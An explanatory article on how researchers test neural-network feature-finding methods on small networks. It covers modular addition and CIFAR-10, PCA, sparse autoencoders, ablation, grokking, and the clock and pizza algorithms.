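# Modular addition and CIFAR-10 as tests of methods for finding features in neural networks

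## What is a feature-finding method, and why test it on a small network?

A feature-finding method is a procedure that takes the numbers inside a trained neural network and rewrites them as a set of candidate features. A feature is a quantity that the network represents internally and uses in its computation, such as "this image shows an animal". These methods belong to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies how a network arrives at its outputs. Researchers often try a new method on a small network first. Two common choices are a network that adds whole numbers and keeps the remainder after division by a fixed number (modular addition) and a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes (the CIFAR-10 dataset). *The Local Interaction Basis* (Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2024) tested its method on both of these and then on two language models, where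 it worked much less well.

### Activations, neurons and directions

A neural network computes in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before, computes weighted sums of them, and usually passes each sum through a simple nonlinear function. A common one is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The resulting numbers are the layer's activations, and each place in the list is a neuron. A layer of 500 neurons produces 500 activations for each input, which together form a point, or vector, in a 500-dimensional space with one axis per neuron.

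The obvious place to look for features is in individual neurons. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), a neuron stands for "blue" if its value is large whenever the word "blue" appears and near zero otherwise, and if changing that value by hand pushes the output towards or away from blue things. Many neurons fail this test because they respond strongly to several unrelated things. Researchers call these neurons polysemantic, and they call a neuron or direction that stands for a single thing monosemantic.

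A feature's direction need not line up with any single neuron, as a layer with two neurons can show. Suppose a network represents how animal-like a photograph is and how bright it is. It stores the animal quantity along the direction (0.6, 0.8) and the brightness along (0.8, −0.6), in a layer without ReLU. A photograph with animal strength 5 and brightness 0 gives the activations (3, 4), and one with animal strength 0 and brightness 5 gives (4, −3). Someone who watches only the first neuron sees a 3 and then a 4, and concludes that it responds both to animals and to bright pictures. But multiplying the two activations by 0.6 and 0.8 and adding the results recovers the animal strength, which is 5 for the first photograph and 0 for the second.

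A basis is a set of directions in which every activation vector has exactly one description as a weighted sum. The two neurons form one basis, the animal and brightness directions form another, and converting between them loses no information. Much of feature-finding is a search for a better basis. The neuron axes matter to the computation in layers where ReLU acts on each neuron separately. But in a transformer's residual stream (the running total to which each part of the network adds its output), no operation treats the axes differently from other directions, as Barez and colleagues explain.

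The idea that features are directions is an assumption. It has decent support, since simple linear classifiers can detect many concepts in activations, and adding a direction to the activations can change behaviour in the expected way. There are also counterexamples, and Barez and colleagues treat the assumption as an approximation that holds in some settings. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) add in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that the field still has no satisfying formal definition of a feature, which is a problem for methods meant to find features.

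### PCA, superposition, sparse autoencoders and ablation

Principal component analysis (PCA) is the usual baseline. It collects activations over many inputs, subtracts their mean, and finds the direction along which they vary most. It then finds the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and repeats this for the remaining dimensions. These directions are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, and the eigenvalues give the variance along each. In the two-neuron example, PCA recovers (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6) exactly if animal strength and brightness are uncorrelated and vary by different amounts. If they are uncorrelated but vary by the same amount, every pair of perpendicular directions fits equally well, so PCA cannot identify the right pair. If bright photographs tend to be photographs of animals, PCA returns directions that mix the two features. If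 brightness varies most but no later layer uses it, PCA still ranks brightness first. PCA is fast, stable and needs almost no tuning, so a new method that cannot outperform it is hard to justify.

PCA also cannot return more directions than the layer has neurons, but a layer may hold more features than that, which is called superposition. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates it with three colours in two dimensions. Their directions can be 120 degrees apart, so that the product of any two (multiply matching coordinates and add) is −½. Red alone, at strength 1, then reads as 1 along its own direction and −½ along the other two. ReLU removes the negative readings, and the network recovers red exactly. Red and green together each read as ½, with blue at zero, so the network recovers the right colours at half strength. All three together cancel to zero. This arrangement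 therefore works well only when features are sparse, meaning that few of them are active on any one input. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes the same trade-off, in which a nonlinear readout suppresses the occasional interference but also shrinks the true values.

Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained very small networks and found that the networks do pack features this way, in triangles among other shapes. They also wrote that it was very unclear what carries over to real networks. According to Barez and colleagues, superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models, and polysemantic neurons do not prove it. The animal and brightness example has polysemantic neurons but no superposition, because its two features fit in two dimensions. Bushnaq and colleagues describe the two possibilities that remain, and a method has to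 assume one of them. Either the features outnumber the dimensions and overlap, or they fit within the dimensions but point in directions that don't match individual neurons.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are based on the assumption that networks store features in superposition. An SAE is a small extra network that researchers train on the activations of the network they want to understand. Its encoder turns an activation vector *h* into a list of numbers *z*, most of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds *h* as a sum of directions weighted by *z*. The set of directions is usually overcomplete, meaning that it has more directions than *h* has dimensions. In the standard version, training minimises the squared error of the rebuilt vector plus a penalty, λ times the sum of the absolute values in *z*. A larger λ leaves fewer directions active but makes the rebuilt vector less accurate.

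Many SAE directions are easier to interpret than neurons, but they are less dependable than they look. Barez and colleagues report that two SAEs that differ only in their seed, the random starting point of training, often share fewer than half of their features. An SAE's copy of the activations can also be poor. Sharkey and colleagues recount that when researchers replaced activations in GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, with the output of an SAE with 16 million directions, GPT-4's performance fell to that of a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

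Ablation is the standard check on whether a network uses a candidate feature. The researcher removes the feature, commonly by setting it to zero or to its average value, runs the rest of the network, and measures how far performance drops. For example, a photograph with animal strength 5 and brightness 5 has activations (7, 1) in the two-neuron layer. Removing the animal direction leaves (4, −3), and the measured brightness is still 5. Setting the first neuron to zero instead leaves (0, 1), which distorts both features, giving an animal strength of 0.8 and a brightness of −0.6. A researcher can also ablate a single connection, changing what one later feature receives from an earlier one while keeping everything else the same.

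A large drop in performance after ablation is hard to interpret, because ablation can put the network into a state that no real input would produce, and that state may itself cause the drop. A small drop is ambiguous too, because another part of the network may be doing the same job.

### Why a large network cannot mark the answers

Suppose a method returns ten thousand directions from a language model, and a person looks through the texts that activate direction 4,017 and decides that it stands for surnames. Nobody has a list of the model's true features to check this against, and the person's judgment is weak evidence because people find patterns easily. Sharkey and colleagues cite work in which arbitrarily chosen directions also yielded plausible explanations. In another study they describe, annotators gave very different meanings to the same directions in the language model BERT, depending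 on which collection of text supplied the examples.

Without the list, a researcher can still measure how well an SAE copies the activations and how few directions it needs. But several different sets of directions can copy the same activations about equally well, especially when the directions overlap a lot, so the researcher can't tell from a good score which set the network uses. Barez and colleagues note that better scores do not reliably lead to better results when someone uses the features. They also criticize papers that show hand-picked examples, leave out failures, and never compare the method with random directions or plain neurons.

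Ablation helps here because it tests the network directly and does not rely on anyone's impression of it. It can show that a direction matters, but not that the direction is a single feature rather than a blend of two, or that the method has found every feature.

### What a small network offers instead

The main attraction of a small network is that researchers can check a method's output against an independently established account of what the network computes. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing Is Believing*, call algorithmic datasets (those that follow an exact rule, like addition) ideal for benchmarking interpretability methods because they are mathematically well understood. This is a good reason, but the mathematics only establishes the rule that produces the right outputs, not how a particular network computes them. Sharkey and colleagues point out that a person might do modular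 addition with ordinary carries, whereas a small transformer learned a strategy based on waves that researchers understood only in retrospect. Checking a method therefore requires an account of the network's mechanism, which researchers have to work out by analyzing the network itself.

Researchers can avoid that work by writing a short program and compiling it directly into a network's weights, so that they know the mechanism from the start. Sharkey and colleagues list this among the ways to obtain a ground truth. But such a network is not produced by training, which may arrange features in ways that a programmer would not think of.

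Some small networks also have few enough possible inputs that researchers can check them all. Bushnaq and colleagues used addition modulo 113, which has 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. A claim that some direction never affects the output can therefore be tested on every pair, whereas a sample of text might miss the exceptions.

Small networks also take little time and computing power to retrain. Liu and colleagues ran their experiments on an ordinary computer processor, usually in minutes and never for more than two hours. Researchers can therefore repeat an experiment with many seeds to check whether a result depends on the network's random starting weights. *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) compares hundreds of learned circuits (parts of a network that carry out one piece of a computation) in networks that do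 modular addition. Retraining a frontier language model hundreds of times for a similar comparison would not be feasible.

### The two tasks

Modular addition works like a clock face, where five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. With 113 in place of twelve, 100 + 50 is 37, because 150 divided by 113 leaves a remainder of 37. The network receives two numbers from 0 to 112 and must output their sum modulo 113. Every question has one correct answer, and a trained network can answer nearly all of them correctly. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues call the task a standard testbed for toy interpretability research. Several groups have worked out what such networks do inside. They agree that the networks represent numbers with waves of a few frequencies, but still disagree about how the waves combine.

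CIFAR-10 is a collection of 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 pixels by 32, in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Six of the classes are animals and four are vehicles, though Bushnaq and colleagues count five of each. The network receives each photograph as 3,072 numbers, one each for the red, green and blue of every pixel. Each number can take 256 values, so the count of possible inputs has more than 7,000 digits, and no one can test them all. There is also no formula for working out the class from the pixels, so all anyone knows for certain is the labels that people supplied.

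The networks that Bushnaq and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 classified between 46.6% and 48.4% of test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. Because they get more than half of the images wrong, even a perfect theory of how to recognise a frog would not describe what they do. A researcher can still use the labels to check one feature at a time, for instance by testing whether some direction separates animals from vehicles. But the labels don't provide a full list of features, so a researcher can't use them to tell how many a method has missed. For modular addition, researchers have something close to a full list to check a method's results against. CIFAR-10 is closer to the situation in a large network, where there is no such list, but the networks are small enough that experiments take little compute.

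### What a test can show

A good result on either task may support three claims, and papers do not always keep them apart.

The most modest claim is that the method works as designed. If it is meant to discard directions that no later layer uses, a researcher can ablate those directions and check whether performance holds up. This test doesn't require knowing in advance which features the network uses, so CIFAR-10 works as well as addition. But it proves rather little, because an SAE can produce a sparse and accurate copy of the network's activations, as it was trained to do, even if its directions aren't the ones the network uses.

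A stronger claim is that the method beats a baseline, which in the work discussed here is mostly PCA. The comparison has to use the same networks, the same measure, and several seeds. Barez and colleagues warn that if the difference between two methods is smaller than the variation in one method's results across seeds, it can't be attributed to the method. Bushnaq and colleagues trained five networks for each of their small tasks, which is enough to catch a result that depends on one unusual network but leaves small differences uncertain.

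Most readers care whether the method will work on other networks, especially large language models. A good result on a small network cannot establish this. Sharkey and colleagues compare the modular addition transformer to the fruit flies and mice that biologists study, and they worry that research on toy models rewards methods that fail to generalise. A toy network may satisfy an assumption that the method depends on and that larger networks violate. For example, Bushnaq and colleagues assumed that features do not outnumber dimensions. If that is true of a network that adds numbers but not of one that writes English, success on the first does not show that the method will work on the second. Failure on a small network is hard to interpret for the same reason. An SAE may do badly on a network without superposition because it has nothing to untangle, which would be a poor reason to reject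 it for networks with superposition.

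## What does a network trained on modular addition compute?

A small transformer trained to add numbers modulo 113 turns each number into an angle on a circle, adds the two angles, and gives its highest score to the answer whose angle matches the total. Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked this out from the network's weights and activations in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). Researchers now use their account as the known answer when they test feature-finding methods on this task, although later papers have proposed revisions and a rival account nicknamed the "pizza".

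### The network and its late jump in accuracy

The network receives a number *a*, a number *b* and an equals sign. Each number arrives as a list with a 1 in that number's position and zeros everywhere else, so nothing in the input shows that 56 comes after 55. The network has to learn the order of the numbers from the examples.

An embedding matrix first replaces each symbol with a list of 128 numbers. An attention layer then moves information from the positions of *a* and *b* to the position of the equals sign. Its four heads work in parallel, each taking a weighted average of information from the other positions. A layer of 512 ReLU neurons then processes the output, and a final matrix turns the result into 113 scores, or logits, one for each possible answer. The network's answer is the one with the highest logit.

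Training also depends on how much probability the network gives the right answer. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total. The loss is minus the natural logarithm of the right answer's probability. It is ln 113, or about 4.73, when the network gives all 113 answers the same probability, and zero when the network gives the right answer a probability of 1.

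Nanda and colleagues trained their network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs (about 3,830) and kept the rest for testing. Training lasted 40,000 epochs, or passes through the training pairs. They also used strong weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so a weight stays large only if it keeps lowering the loss.

The network soon gave the correct output for every training pair but did badly on the others, as it would if it had memorised a table. After about 10,000 epochs, accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. In *Grokking Modular Addition* (Balcells, 2024), a notebook that replicates the analysis, the training loss falls below one millionth after just over 1,000 epochs, but the test loss takes around 14,000.

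This late jump from memorising to generalising is called grokking, after Robert Heinlein's word for a deep, alien kind of understanding. According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025), a researcher discovered it after going on holiday and forgetting to stop a training run. Power and colleagues first reported it in 2022, in two-layer transformers. Some researchers then suspected that the transformer architecture was responsible, according to *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025), until others observed grokking in different kinds of network.

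### Adding numbers as angles

On the 113-point clock face, the number *a* sits at an angle of 2π*a*/113 radians, so consecutive numbers are about 3.19 degrees apart. Adding two numbers means adding their angles. A full turn returns to the same point, so the resulting position gives the remainder when the sum is divided by 113.

The network uses several such clocks at once, running at different speeds. On the clock with frequency *k*, a whole number, each step of one moves the hand *k* times as far, so the number *a* puts the hand at an angle of 2π*ka*/113. Adding 113 moves the hand exactly *k* full turns, so this clock also gives the right remainder. The algorithm has four steps, in which *w* stands for 2π*k*/113.

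1. The embedding matrix looks up the coordinates of both numbers on each clock: cos(*wa*), sin(*wa*), cos(*wb*) and sin(*wb*).

2. The attention layer and the neurons combine these into the coordinates of the sum, which by the standard trigonometric identities are

   cos(*w*(*a*+*b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*)

   sin(*w*(*a*+*b*)) = sin(*wa*)cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*)sin(*wb*)

3. For every candidate answer *c*, the output weights compare the angle of the sum with the angle of *c*:

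   cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*)) = cos(*w*(*a*+*b*))cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a*+*b*))sin(*wc*)

4. The network adds up these values over all its frequencies, and the total is the logit for *c*.

A network can do the comparison in step 3 with a weighted sum, because cos(*wc*) and sin(*wc*) are the same for every input and the output matrix can store them as weights. Step 2 is harder because it multiplies one activation by another, which a weighted sum can't do.

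Attention can, because a head's weights depend on the input. In Nanda and colleagues' network, the share of a head's attention that goes to *a* is roughly ½ + α(cos(*wa*) − cos(*wb*)), where α is a constant, plus a similar term in sines. The rest goes to *b*. Leave out the sine term, and suppose the head copies the sine of each number. Its output is then

½(sin(*wa*) + sin(*wb*)) + α(cos(*wa*) − cos(*wb*))(sin(*wa*) − sin(*wb*))

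Multiplying out the second part gives −α(cos(*wa*)sin(*wb*) + sin(*wa*)cos(*wb*)), which equals −α sin(*w*(*a*+*b*)). It also gives some other terms, which the later layers have to cancel or leave unused. In the network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely, two of the four heads form products this way, each at a single frequency. The other two mainly make the existing waves larger. The neurons have to form the remaining products, which they can do because ReLU is not linear. When a neuron applies ReLU to the sum of a wave in *a* and a wave in *b*, its output contains products of the two.

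### A worked example: 55 + 71

The sum of 55 and 71 is 126, which leaves a remainder of 13 when divided by 113. On the clock with frequency 1, 55 is at 175.2 degrees and 71 is at 226.2 degrees. Their coordinates, cosine first, are (−0.997, 0.083) and (−0.692, −0.722). The identities in step 2 give a cosine of about 0.75 and a sine of about 0.66 for the sum. These are the coordinates of 13, which is at 41.4 degrees.

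In step 3, the correct answer, 13, scores cos(0) = 1. The next answer, 14, scores cos(2π/113) ≈ 0.9985. The gap is only 0.0015, so a small error anywhere in the network could rank 14 above 13.

No other single frequency would do better. Because 113 is prime, a hand that moves in steps of any length *k* visits all 113 points before it repeats, so some wrong answer always lands next to the correct one and scores 0.998. At frequency 36, the answers 22 places away land there, because 36 × 22 is 792, which is seven full turns of 113 points plus one.

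However, the wrong answers that score almost as high as the right one differ from frequency to frequency, so adding the scores across frequencies separates the right answer from the others. One of the networks that Bushnaq and colleagues trained relies mainly on frequencies 36, 38 and 49. If all three have equal weight, the scores for 55 + 71 are as follows.

| Candidate answers | Places from 13 | Frequency 1 alone | Frequency 36 | Frequency 38 | Frequency 49 | Sum of 36, 38 and 49 |
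|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 12 and 14 | 1 | 0.998 | −0.418 | −0.516 | −0.914 | −1.848 |
| 4 and 22 | 9 | 0.877 | 0.672 | 0.986 | 0.819 | 2.477 |
| 35 and 104 | 22 | 0.341 | 0.998 | −0.802 | −0.969 | −0.773 |
| 66 and 73 | 53 | −0.981 | 0.750 | 0.443 | 0.994 | 2.187 |

The immediate neighbours, 12 and 14, now score −1.848. The answers 22 places away still get 0.998 from frequency 36, but the other two frequencies make their total scores negative. Of the 112 wrong answers, 4 and 22 score highest, with 2.477 each. Both are nine places from the right answer. The right answer therefore scores 0.52 more than any wrong answer, a margin more than 300 times larger than with frequency 1 alone.

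A larger lead matters because softmax depends on the differences between logits. A gap of 10 makes the right answer about 22,000 times as probable as its closest rival. To reach that gap, the network would have to multiply its scores by about 6,500 with frequency 1 alone, but by about 19 with the three frequencies. Larger scores generally require larger weights, which weight decay penalises. Nanda and colleagues give essentially this explanation for why their networks combine several frequencies. Their main network uses the five frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Weighted equally, these give the right answer a score of 5 and its strongest rival, 16 places away, a score of 2.59.

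The transformers that Nanda and colleagues trained with weight decay used between two and five frequencies, although by this argument a network should use every frequency it can. There are 56 different frequencies, because frequency 113 − *k* gives the same cosine wave as frequency *k*. Using all 56 would give the right answer a score of 56 and every wrong answer a score of −½. The larger margin explains why one frequency is too few, but not why these networks used so few.

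### Labelling any activation by its frequencies

The waves can also describe any activation in the network, including the candidate features that a method returns. Running the network on all 12,769 pairs gives one value of the activation for each pair. In the notebook, Balcells arranges these values in a grid with 113 rows for *a* and 113 columns for *b*. For most neurons, the grid shows a regular pattern of repeating patches.

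A two-dimensional Fourier transform rewrites this grid as a constant plus a sum of waves of the form

*A* cos(2π(*ka* + *mb* + φ)/113)

where *k* and *m* are whole-number frequencies, *A* is the height of the wave, and φ shifts it sideways. The transform loses no information, and any grid needs at most 6,384 such waves. In a trained network nearly all of them have a height close to zero, so a short list is enough.

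The waves do not overlap statistically, so the variance of the activation is the sum of the variances of its waves, and a wave of height *A* contributes *A*²/2. Suppose a neuron's activation is

5 + 3 cos(2π(7*a* + 7*b*)/113) + 2 cos(2π(31*a* + 31*b*)/113)

The constant 5 contributes no variance, the first wave contributes 4.5 and the second contributes 2, so the two waves account for 69% and 31% of the total. Bushnaq and colleagues label features with these percentages, as in "70% cos(7x + 7y) + 30% cos(31x + 31y)". A direction with 95% of its variance at one frequency is close to monosemantic, while the neuron above mixes two frequencies.

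The label also shows how far the calculation has got. A wave in 7*a* depends on only one input, so the inputs have not yet been added. A wave in 7*a* + 7*b* has the same value for every pair of inputs with the same sum, which is what the output layer needs. Equal amounts of waves in 7*a* + 7*b* and 7*a* − 7*b* indicate a product of waves in 7*a* and 7*b*, because cos(*x*)cos(*y*) is half of cos(*x*+*y*) plus half of cos(*x*−*y*). Bushnaq and colleagues write the label as a product whenever that is shorter.

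Their labels leave out the shift φ, so a cosine wave and a sine wave of the same frequency get the same label, although they are separate coordinates and the network needs both. Each frequency should therefore give up to two pure features, and a network with five frequencies should have ten of them just before the output. Researchers can check a method's results against these features.

A label describes what an activation contains but doesn't show whether the network uses it. In Nanda and colleagues' main network, the embedding matrix contains six frequencies, but the later layers make significant use of only five. A method could correctly report the sixth as present and still be wrong to count it as part of the computation.

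### The evidence that the network works this way

A network can have periodic activations without using the clock algorithm, so Nanda and colleagues checked each step of the algorithm separately. They mostly report the share of variance that a formula explains, where 100% means the formula reproduces all of the variation.

For the first step, they applied a Fourier transform to the embedding matrix and found only those six of the 56 frequencies at any notable strength. In each attention head, a wave of a single frequency explains between 97.9% and 99.1% of the variance in how the head divides its attention.

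If the account is right, the combined matrix that leads from the 512 neurons to the 113 logits should use only ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. An approximation built from ten such directions differs from the real matrix by less than 0.55% of its size. The neurons' activations along each direction should also follow cos(*w*(*a*+*b*)) or sin(*w*(*a*+*b*)), and a single term of that form explains between 93.2% and 98.2% of the variance along each of the ten. This is strong evidence for step 2, because the matrix could have used the right directions even if the activations along them had followed some other function.

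The full formula, a weighted sum of five cosines, explains 95% of the variance in the logits. There are 113 logits for each of 12,769 pairs, or about 1.4 million values, and the formula fits them with five adjustable numbers. The remaining 5% seems to be noise that slightly worsens the network's predictions, because the test loss fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ when Nanda and colleagues replaced the logits with the formula.

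The account fits individual neurons less closely than it fits the network's overall calculation. For 433 of the 512 neurons, waves of a single frequency and their products explain more than 85% of the neuron's variance. Replacing these neurons' activations with the fitted formulas raised the loss by only 3% and left accuracy unchanged. The other 79 neurons fit this description less well.

The ablation results are the most direct evidence that the network depends on these waves. Removing any one of the five key frequencies from the logits raised the loss significantly, while removing any other frequency did no harm. Removing everything except the key frequencies lowered the loss by 70%. In the neurons' output, keeping only the ten directions halved the loss, while keeping everything except them raised it to 5.27, worse than giving all 113 answers equal probability.

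Measuring only accuracy can hide the effect of such an ablation. In the worked example, dropping frequency 49 leaves the right answer with a score of 2 and the next-highest answer with 1.96. The network would still choose correctly, so its accuracy would not change, but the right answer's lead would shrink from 0.52 to 0.04 and the loss would rise.

Nanda and colleagues repeated the analysis on four other networks that differed only in their random seed. All four used the same algorithm, but each had a different set of three or four frequencies. For example, one used 2, 9, 19 and 31, and another used 40, 44 and 53. Without their key frequencies, the four networks had losses between 6.5 and 11. Because the frequencies vary, a researcher who wants to check a method against the known answer has to work them out again for each trained network.

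The account also held, though less consistently, when they changed the set-up. They trained transformers with two layers, with a modulus of 53 or 109 instead of 113, and with different amounts of data, and every one that generalised under weight decay used some version of the algorithm. The sum of cosines explained more than 90% of the variance in the logits for most of these networks, but only 63.9% for one that was trained on 80% of the pairs and used two frequencies. They also trained networks with dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, instead of weight decay. The embeddings of these networks were not concentrated on a few frequencies, and some of the networks had eight or nine key frequencies.

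*Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (Rangamani, 2025) found the same strategy in a recurrent network, which reads its input one symbol at a time and has no attention layer. The network used six frequencies for addition modulo 113. Removing any one of them left accuracy at 99.4% or higher, while removing all six reduced it to chance.

### How the waves replace the memorised answers

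Once Nanda and colleagues knew the key frequencies, they measured how much the network had relied on them at earlier points in training. To compute restricted loss, they kept only the key frequencies in the logits, which showed how well the waves worked alone. To compute excluded loss, they removed the key frequencies and tested the network on its training pairs, which showed how well it did without the waves. Memorised answers spread across all frequencies, so removing five should hardly affect them.

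For the first 1,400 epochs, the network memorised the training pairs. Its training loss and excluded loss both fell, which means that the waves contributed nothing. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, training and test loss barely moved, but excluded loss rose throughout, so the network was coming to depend on the waves even for pairs it had already memorised. Restricted loss also began to fall. Between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, the weights shrank sharply and test loss dropped suddenly.

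So the waves formed gradually and were mostly complete before accuracy on new pairs jumped. Until then, the memorised answers still contributed to the logits, which did not help with pairs outside the training set. Accuracy jumped when weight decay removed these contributions.

Nanda and colleagues suggest that this happens because memorising more pairs takes more total weight, while the clock algorithm takes the same amount however many pairs there are. Weight decay therefore favours the clock algorithm once there are enough examples. Their experiments with different amounts of data fit this explanation. Networks trained on at least 60% of the pairs generalised without delay, while networks trained on 10% or 20% had still not generalised after 40,000 epochs. Grokking did not occur without weight decay or another form of regularisation (a training rule that discourages complicated solutions).

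Barez and colleagues similarly describe grokking as a competition between a memorising circuit and a generalising one. They report that this explanation led researchers to predict "ungrokking", in which a network loses its general solution, and that experiments confirmed the prediction.

The clock algorithm is therefore a fair description only of a network that has finished training. At epoch 8,000, the same network contains a partly formed clock algorithm and many memorised answers. A feature-finding method that returned a jumble of directions at that point might be describing the network correctly. Bushnaq and colleagues trained their five networks for 60,000 epochs, and test loss dropped sharply about a third of the way through. All five then answered every pair correctly, including those outside the training set.

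## How certain is the known answer for modular addition?

Researchers are fairly certain which frequencies a trained network uses, but less certain how it combines them. Since Nanda and colleagues published the clock algorithm in 2023, other groups have described a second algorithm, worked out what the individual neurons contribute, and argued that the two algorithms are really one. Anyone who scores a feature-finding method on this task needs to know which claims still hold.

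### The pizza algorithm

In Nanda and colleagues' network, the attention heads do part of the multiplication that the clock algorithm needs. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained one-layer transformers whose attention heads could not do this, because every head gave *a* and *b* the same weight whatever the numbers were. These networks still learned to add modulo 59.

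With fixed attention, the heads can only average the two inputs. On a clock face, the midpoint between 1 and 3 lies inside the circle, in the direction of 2. The midpoint between 12 and 4 lies in the same direction but closer to the centre, and the midpoint between 6 and 10 lies on the opposite side, in the direction of 8. All three pairs add up to 4 on the clock, and all three midpoints lie on the line through 2 and 8. Every other sum has its own line through the centre. The points nearest to a given line form two opposite slices, which give the pizza algorithm its name.

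With *w* = 2π*k*/59 for frequency *k*, the midpoint is

cos(*w*(*a*−*b*)/2) × (cos(*w*(*a*+*b*)/2), sin(*w*(*a*+*b*)/2))

The direction of this point gives half the angle of the sum, so the network still has to double it. It can do this with absolute values, because |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| is roughly cos 2*t*, and two ReLU neurons make an absolute value: |*x*| = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*). Taking absolute values also makes the two ends of each line equivalent. The score for a candidate answer *c* is then approximately

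|cos(*w*(*a*−*b*)/2)| cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*))

The second factor is the clock algorithm's score. The first depends on how far apart the two inputs are, and it causes the pizza algorithm's main failure. On a clock face, the pairs 1 and 7, 2 and 8, and 3 and 9 all have their midpoint at the centre, although their sums are 8, 10 and 12. With an odd modulus, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some come close. At frequency 1 with modulus 59, two numbers 29 places apart have a first factor of 0.027, so the right answer scores barely higher than the others. Using several frequencies helps because numbers that are opposite at one frequency are usually not opposite at another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle of a fixed-attention network's embeddings, the network's accuracy fell to 32.8%.

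Two measures distinguish the clock and pizza algorithms. Gradient symmetry compares how a logit responds to a small change in the embedding of *a* and to the same change in the embedding of *b*. The responses are identical if the network only uses the average of the two embeddings, but generally differ if it multiplies one by the other. The average similarity was 99.4% in a network with fixed attention and 33.4% in one with ordinary attention. Distance irrelevance measures how much the right answer's logit varies among pairs with the same difference *a*−*b*, as a fraction of its variation over all pairs. A low value means that the logit depends mostly on the difference, as the pizza formula predicts. The fixed-attention network scored 0.17 and the ordinary one 0.85. When only one circle was kept at a time in the fixed-attention network, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance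 in the logits and the clock formula about 75%.

Zhong and colleagues also trained networks with a mixture of fixed and learned attention. As the share of learned attention rose, the networks switched rather sharply from the pizza algorithm to the clock algorithm, and wider networks switched at a larger share. Some networks may have used pizza at some frequencies and clock at the others.

A less often repeated result in "The Clock and the Pizza" is that only 34% of its one-layer networks, and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers, had embeddings that passed its test for circles. The other embeddings included lines and three-dimensional curves, which the paper left for later work. The test required the four largest principal components of the embeddings to match pure waves almost perfectly, so some networks that failed may still have used waves. Even so, the clock and pizza algorithms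 do not account for everything these networks learned.

Muşat (2024), in *Clustering and Alignment*, found another exception in a much smaller network, which added modulo 17 and had two-dimensional embeddings. Most runs arranged the numbers in a grid. At most 18 in 100 formed a circle, depending on the strength of weight decay. The networks with circles generalised better than those with grids, but they still averaged no more than 77.4% accuracy on unseen pairs, so this is weak evidence about networks that solve the task completely.

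### Neurons as rectangles under a curve

Zhong and colleagues ran every input through the neurons and confirmed that they double the angle, but this test doesn't show how the 512 neurons do so together. In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) found the explanation in the weights. They also used fixed attention and a modulus of 59.

Most neurons in their main network respond to a single frequency, and each has a preferred direction on that frequency's circle. A neuron is active when the midpoint of the two inputs lies within 90 degrees of its preferred direction, and it adds most to the score of the answer at twice the angle of that direction. The contributions of neurons on either side of the midpoint largely balance, so the scores peak at the right answer. If the midpoint lies on the other side of the centre, the neurons that point the opposite way are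 active instead. They raise the scores of the same answers, because doubling a difference of 180 degrees gives a full turn.

An infinite number of neurons with evenly spread directions φ would compute an integral exactly:

∫ ReLU(cos(*w*(*a*+*b*)/2 + φ)) cos(*wc* + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*)), with φ running from −π to π

A real network approximates the area under this curve with rectangles, one per neuron. Each rectangle's height is the curve's value at the neuron's φ, and the size of the neuron's weights gives its width. If eight evenly spaced neurons share one frequency and one of them points exactly at the midpoint, the rectangles for the right answer add up to 0.785, while the true area is 0.667. With 16 neurons, they add up to 0.693. The main network has 512 neurons for four key frequencies, and its actual error was between 3% and 5%.

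This description also lets us bound the error without running the network on any input. The part of the curve that comes from the absolute value in ReLU is never steeper than 2, so within each rectangle it can differ from the rectangle's top by at most twice the distance from φ. Adding up these bounds gives a maximum error that depends only on the weights, so one short calculation covers all 205,379 combinations of *a*, *b* and *c*. With an allowance for output angles that are not exactly doubled, the bound was between 48% and 70% of the integral's average size.

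Any limit below 100% shows that the description captures something real about the weights, because a wrong description would give a useless limit. But these limits are 10 to 16 times the actual error, mainly because the rectangles overlap in some places and leave gaps in others, and Yip and colleagues had no quick way to calculate how much these errors cancel. The limits also apply only to the layer of neurons, not to the accuracy of the whole network.

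The account fits most networks. Of 151 networks trained with different seeds, 100 had no neuron whose main frequency differed between its input and output, and another 27 had fewer than ten such neurons. In those 100 networks, the measured errors were below 10% for 82% of the frequencies.

Two later proofs suggest that a network can do this in many different ways. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that ReLU neurons with a single frequency each and random phases give the right answer with a probability that approaches 1 as the number of neurons grows. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) proves a similar result for neurons whose weights follow square waves, so the waves need not be smooth.

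### The doubled frequencies

In the main network that Yip and colleagues studied, the clock formula fitted the logits better than the pizza formula did, with an R² (the share of variance explained) of 0.98 against 0.86. Networks with fixed attention should instead produce the pizza algorithm's logits.

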